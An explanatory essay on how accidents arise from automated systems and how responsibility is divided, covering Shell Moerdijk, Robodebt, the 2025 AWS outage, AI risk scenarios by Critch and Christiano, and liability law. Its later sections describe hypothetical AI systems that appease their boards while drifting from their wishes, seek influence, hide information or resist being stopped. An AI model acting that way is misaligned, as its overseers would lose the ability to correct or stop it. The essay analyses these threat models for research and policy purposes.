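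Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, separates three levels of causes: the events, the conditions that directly led to them, and the weaknesses in management, design or oversight that allowed those conditions. The paper applies these levels to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst. The procedure included warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

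The protection system and the relief valves worked as designed. The operators had increased the heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that the liquid and the catalyst could not react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants. The explosion could happen without any equipment breaking because people at Shell had not properly carried out their duties under the company's own procedures for managing change.

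There is limited evidence that STAMP, which Leveson invented, outperforms older methods, and the paper acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. In the best one, experts using a conventional method at a fertiliser plant recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement, and the omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Hindsight is also a problem, because after an accident investigators can nearly always name one more control that somebody might have added. STAMP is probably better for finding remedies than for deciding how much each party is to blame.

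### Robodebt

The replacement test gives a clear result for Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. According to The Conversation, the scheme compared past benefit payments with tax returns, calculated "overpayments" automatically and reduced human investigation of discrepancies. To do this, it averaged people's incomes over time.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in six months of work and then receives benefits for six months with no earnings. The software spreads the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates an overpayment of $500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $6,500 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

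The Robodebt software followed its rules, but the rules were wrong. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme as calling the automation "extremely rigid". According to a summary of the findings by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's provisions on calculating income. Investigators should count the law as part of a system's specification, since no department can authorise software to break it, and by that standard Robodebt was faulty.

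Replacing the averaging rule with a calculation from people's actual fortnightly earnings would have removed the false debts. Because that one change would have been enough, this was not an interaction failure, even though it involved two departments, the tax office's data and private debt collectors.

There was also a coordination problem. The Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the Commission found no evidence that it passed this on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. Poor communication does not fully explain the failure, though, because Human Services had its own reason to ask whether the scheme was legal before it began. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, also reports that a Human Services brief to its minister in January 2015 identified a potential need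 to change the law.

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of $1.2 billion followed in 2020. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). A sealed chapter of its report recommended that the authorities consider civil and criminal action against individuals. Calling Robodebt a failure of automation would hide those people's decisions.

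### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, is harder to classify. It began in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, when other computers could no longer find a database service called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for the service's internet addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put these plans into effect, so that the service can survive if one copy fails. That night, the following happened:

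1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying the plan.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The fast Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan. This left DynamoDB's main address record empty, in a state that the automation could not repair.

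Every Enactor worked as programmed. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans afterwards were each sensible, but the two routines were dangerous together. Amazon ran more than one Enactor for reliability, which also made the collision possible because one could overtake another.

AWS has good reason to call this a latent defect, though it looks like an interaction failure if each Enactor counts as a system. One company owned the Planner and all three Enactors, and the check was meant to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. If the DNS management system (the Planner and Enactors together) counts as one system, it was faulty, and repairing it would have prevented the outage. A practical rule is to treat everything that one owner can specify, test and change as one system. If three companies had each run an Enactor under a separate contract, the same collision would have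 been an interaction failure.

About 82% of the outage came after engineers had repaired the original fault. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers had trouble until 2:20 p.m. Before the repair, Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with the program that manages them. When the database returned, so many servers needed to reconnect that their attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the program.

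The delay then left a backlog of network settings. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was healthy. The load balancers, which spread work across servers, removed this equipment and restored it when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the health checks, which caused further removals. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off part of the automation.

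A management program that reconnected the servers smoothly might have prevented most of this second phase, so even here one repair may have been enough. But besides fixing the original defect, Amazon is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove and slowing incoming work when queues grow. These changes reduce how much a problem in one system affects the next.

### The production web

The Virginia data centres disturbed the grid while doing what their owners wanted, whereas Amazon did not want its database to disappear. The Virginia case shows that systems that satisfy their owners can fail together on a modest scale. Whether they could cause a catastrophe is more disputed.

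In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that automated systems could together cause serious harm even if none of them was faulty. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from other companies. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland,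 drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the story so that companies automate engineering before management in one version, and banks automate themselves to keep up in another. The ending is the same, because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there even if one person wanders off, and no matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might be harder and less useful than reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies.

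In the discussion below the essay, Critch described how a board might lose control. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to meet less often. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists because rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none can arrange it.

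Replacing one of these chief executives with a perfect one would not save anybody, because its company would still have to keep up with the others. Critch's opponents disagree about what would happen if all the chief executives were perfect.

### Would aligned chief executives warn their boards?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected that the story assumes misalignment. He argued that an aligned chief executive would tell its board that the company was heading for disaster and ask humans for help avoiding it. It could compete for resources and still respond to what shareholders wanted done with them. A chief executive that kept the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wanted would be a textbook case of misalignment.

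The original text partly supports this objection. It describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results in the early days of the software. Nobody chose those objectives, and the shareholders of the production web die.

Christiano also doubted that competition would force companies to abandon people, because looking after them would cost a rich economy so little. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens the argument.

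Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99% aligned may seem perfect, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The calculation shows how small errors can accumulate, though it assumes that nobody corrects them. Regular meetings with the board would correct them, so the important question is whether competition would eliminate those meetings. Critch thinks it could, and sees the central failure as a bargaining failure in which the boards cannot agree to keep the meetings.

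Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people could delegate the bargaining problem too. If each AI system reliably serves its user, users can ask their systems to design ways for AI systems to cooperate. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought others might do the same. Carl Shulman added that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that truthful AI advisers would warn their leaders in time. Critch remained less confident and put the chance that a race between competing cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

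Christiano's objection makes the extinction story much less plausible for fully aligned systems, because systems that serve their owners would presumably warn them rather than quietly let them die. But a warning does not always change the outcome. In the layoff model, every firm knows that they will all be worse off if they automate 66.5% of tasks than if they automate 35%, yet each firm still automates 66.5%. A perfectly aligned AI chief executive would explain this to its board and then recommend 66.5%, unless the firms could make an agreement that they would all keep.

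Kosoy offers a way to find such an agreement, but owners would have to accept it, and competition law might forbid it. The systems would also have to be aligned before companies gave up the power to change course. And an agreement among shareholders might not protect outsiders, such as the homeowners in the town with four banks. Critch has therefore shown that aligning each system with its owner may not be enough, but not that a world of well-aligned systems would end in extinction.

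### Christiano's own account of failure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) expects AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Companies might maximise profit by manipulating customers, and police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but this would eventually become too complicated for them to do without AI. They would then gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

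In the second part of the story, failure comes faster. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail, which would put others in conditions unlike those they were trained in. The cascade of failures would become unrecoverable once influence-seeking systems had more to gain from the chaos than from cooperating with people.

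This resembles the production web and the loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* in that many systems contribute and repairing one would not help. But Christiano presents these as the main problems if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. If every system were perfect, most of the harm would disappear. Christiano's median expectation at the time was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

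Recovery is also harder in this scenario than in an ordinary cascade. Amazon's engineers could restart programs and switch off health checks, and the software did not resist. In Christiano's story, the remaining systems are probably too capable for people to get rid of. An investigator who finds a cascade should therefore check whether any system concealed information or resisted being stopped, because slowing the links between systems would not make a system that did either safe.

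### Responsibility among many contributors

Even when investigators find that no system was faulty, people may still be responsible in different ways. They chose what to delegate, set the limits and decided what to monitor.

| Form | What an investigator has to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | Somebody chose the action or rule that did the harm | Officials designed Robodebt around income averaging |
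| Permitting | Somebody had the power and a reason to stop it, and did not | Dutch inspectors let Shell pass despite behaviour they might have labelled as violations |
| Failing to coordinate | Several parties could have shared information or agreed on a limit, and had reason to know that they should | The Virginia utility and data centres did not compare their settings |

The last form depends heavily on what people knew. Before July 2024, a data centre operator could reasonably say that nobody had expected the utility's reconnection attempts to trigger the centre's dip counter. That excuse became much weaker once investigators published their findings. In the town with four banks, a supervisor who sees the totals may bear more responsibility than any one bank.

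Victims of AI-related harm can already sue under tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) and contract law. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether these frameworks are adequate, partly because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

When several parties are liable, the rules for dividing damages can determine how much the victim recovers. Suppose a victim loses $1 million, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to a software developer, 30% to a bank and 20% to a data supplier. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt, the victim collects $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the bank or the data supplier, which then bears the risk that the developer can't pay.

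Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of environmental harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, proposes a similar exception for generative AI, covering negligent deployers and users. Jurors tend to shift blame from the AI system to its user, which can reduce what victims receive. The results suggest that jurors would not find innocent deployers negligent just to get victims paid. The study acknowledges that the exception could be expensive for small developers and slow their innovation.

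Neither rule helps much with a pure interaction failure. Both divide damages among parties who were at fault, and each bank in the town may have taken reasonable care of its own software. The victims would have to persuade a court that reasonable care includes finding out how other firms' systems react. The European Union's recent Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims can base a claim on a defect instead of carelessness, but a product that works as intended may not be defective.

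The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "many-hands problem". The Act assigns duties to companies by role, but some companies that supply the tools AI agents use fall outside its main categories.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) finds a precedent in corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity, so victims don't have to work out which employee did what. It suggests creating similar structures for groups of AI agents. Arbel and colleagues propose a specific one, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. It could own property and be sued, and a digital certificate would connect each of its actions to its owners. This would help in the home network case, where nobody could identify the agent responsible, but less in the town, where everyone already knows who owns the four banks.

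When no culprit is obvious, people may choose one anyway. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* warns of an instinct to look for a human scapegoat and says that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no single end. The loan officer with 72 seconds for each file would be easy to blame because the officer's name is on every approval. A fairer investigation would also examine who set the workload, who knew that the approvals had become a formality, and who had the authority to change either.
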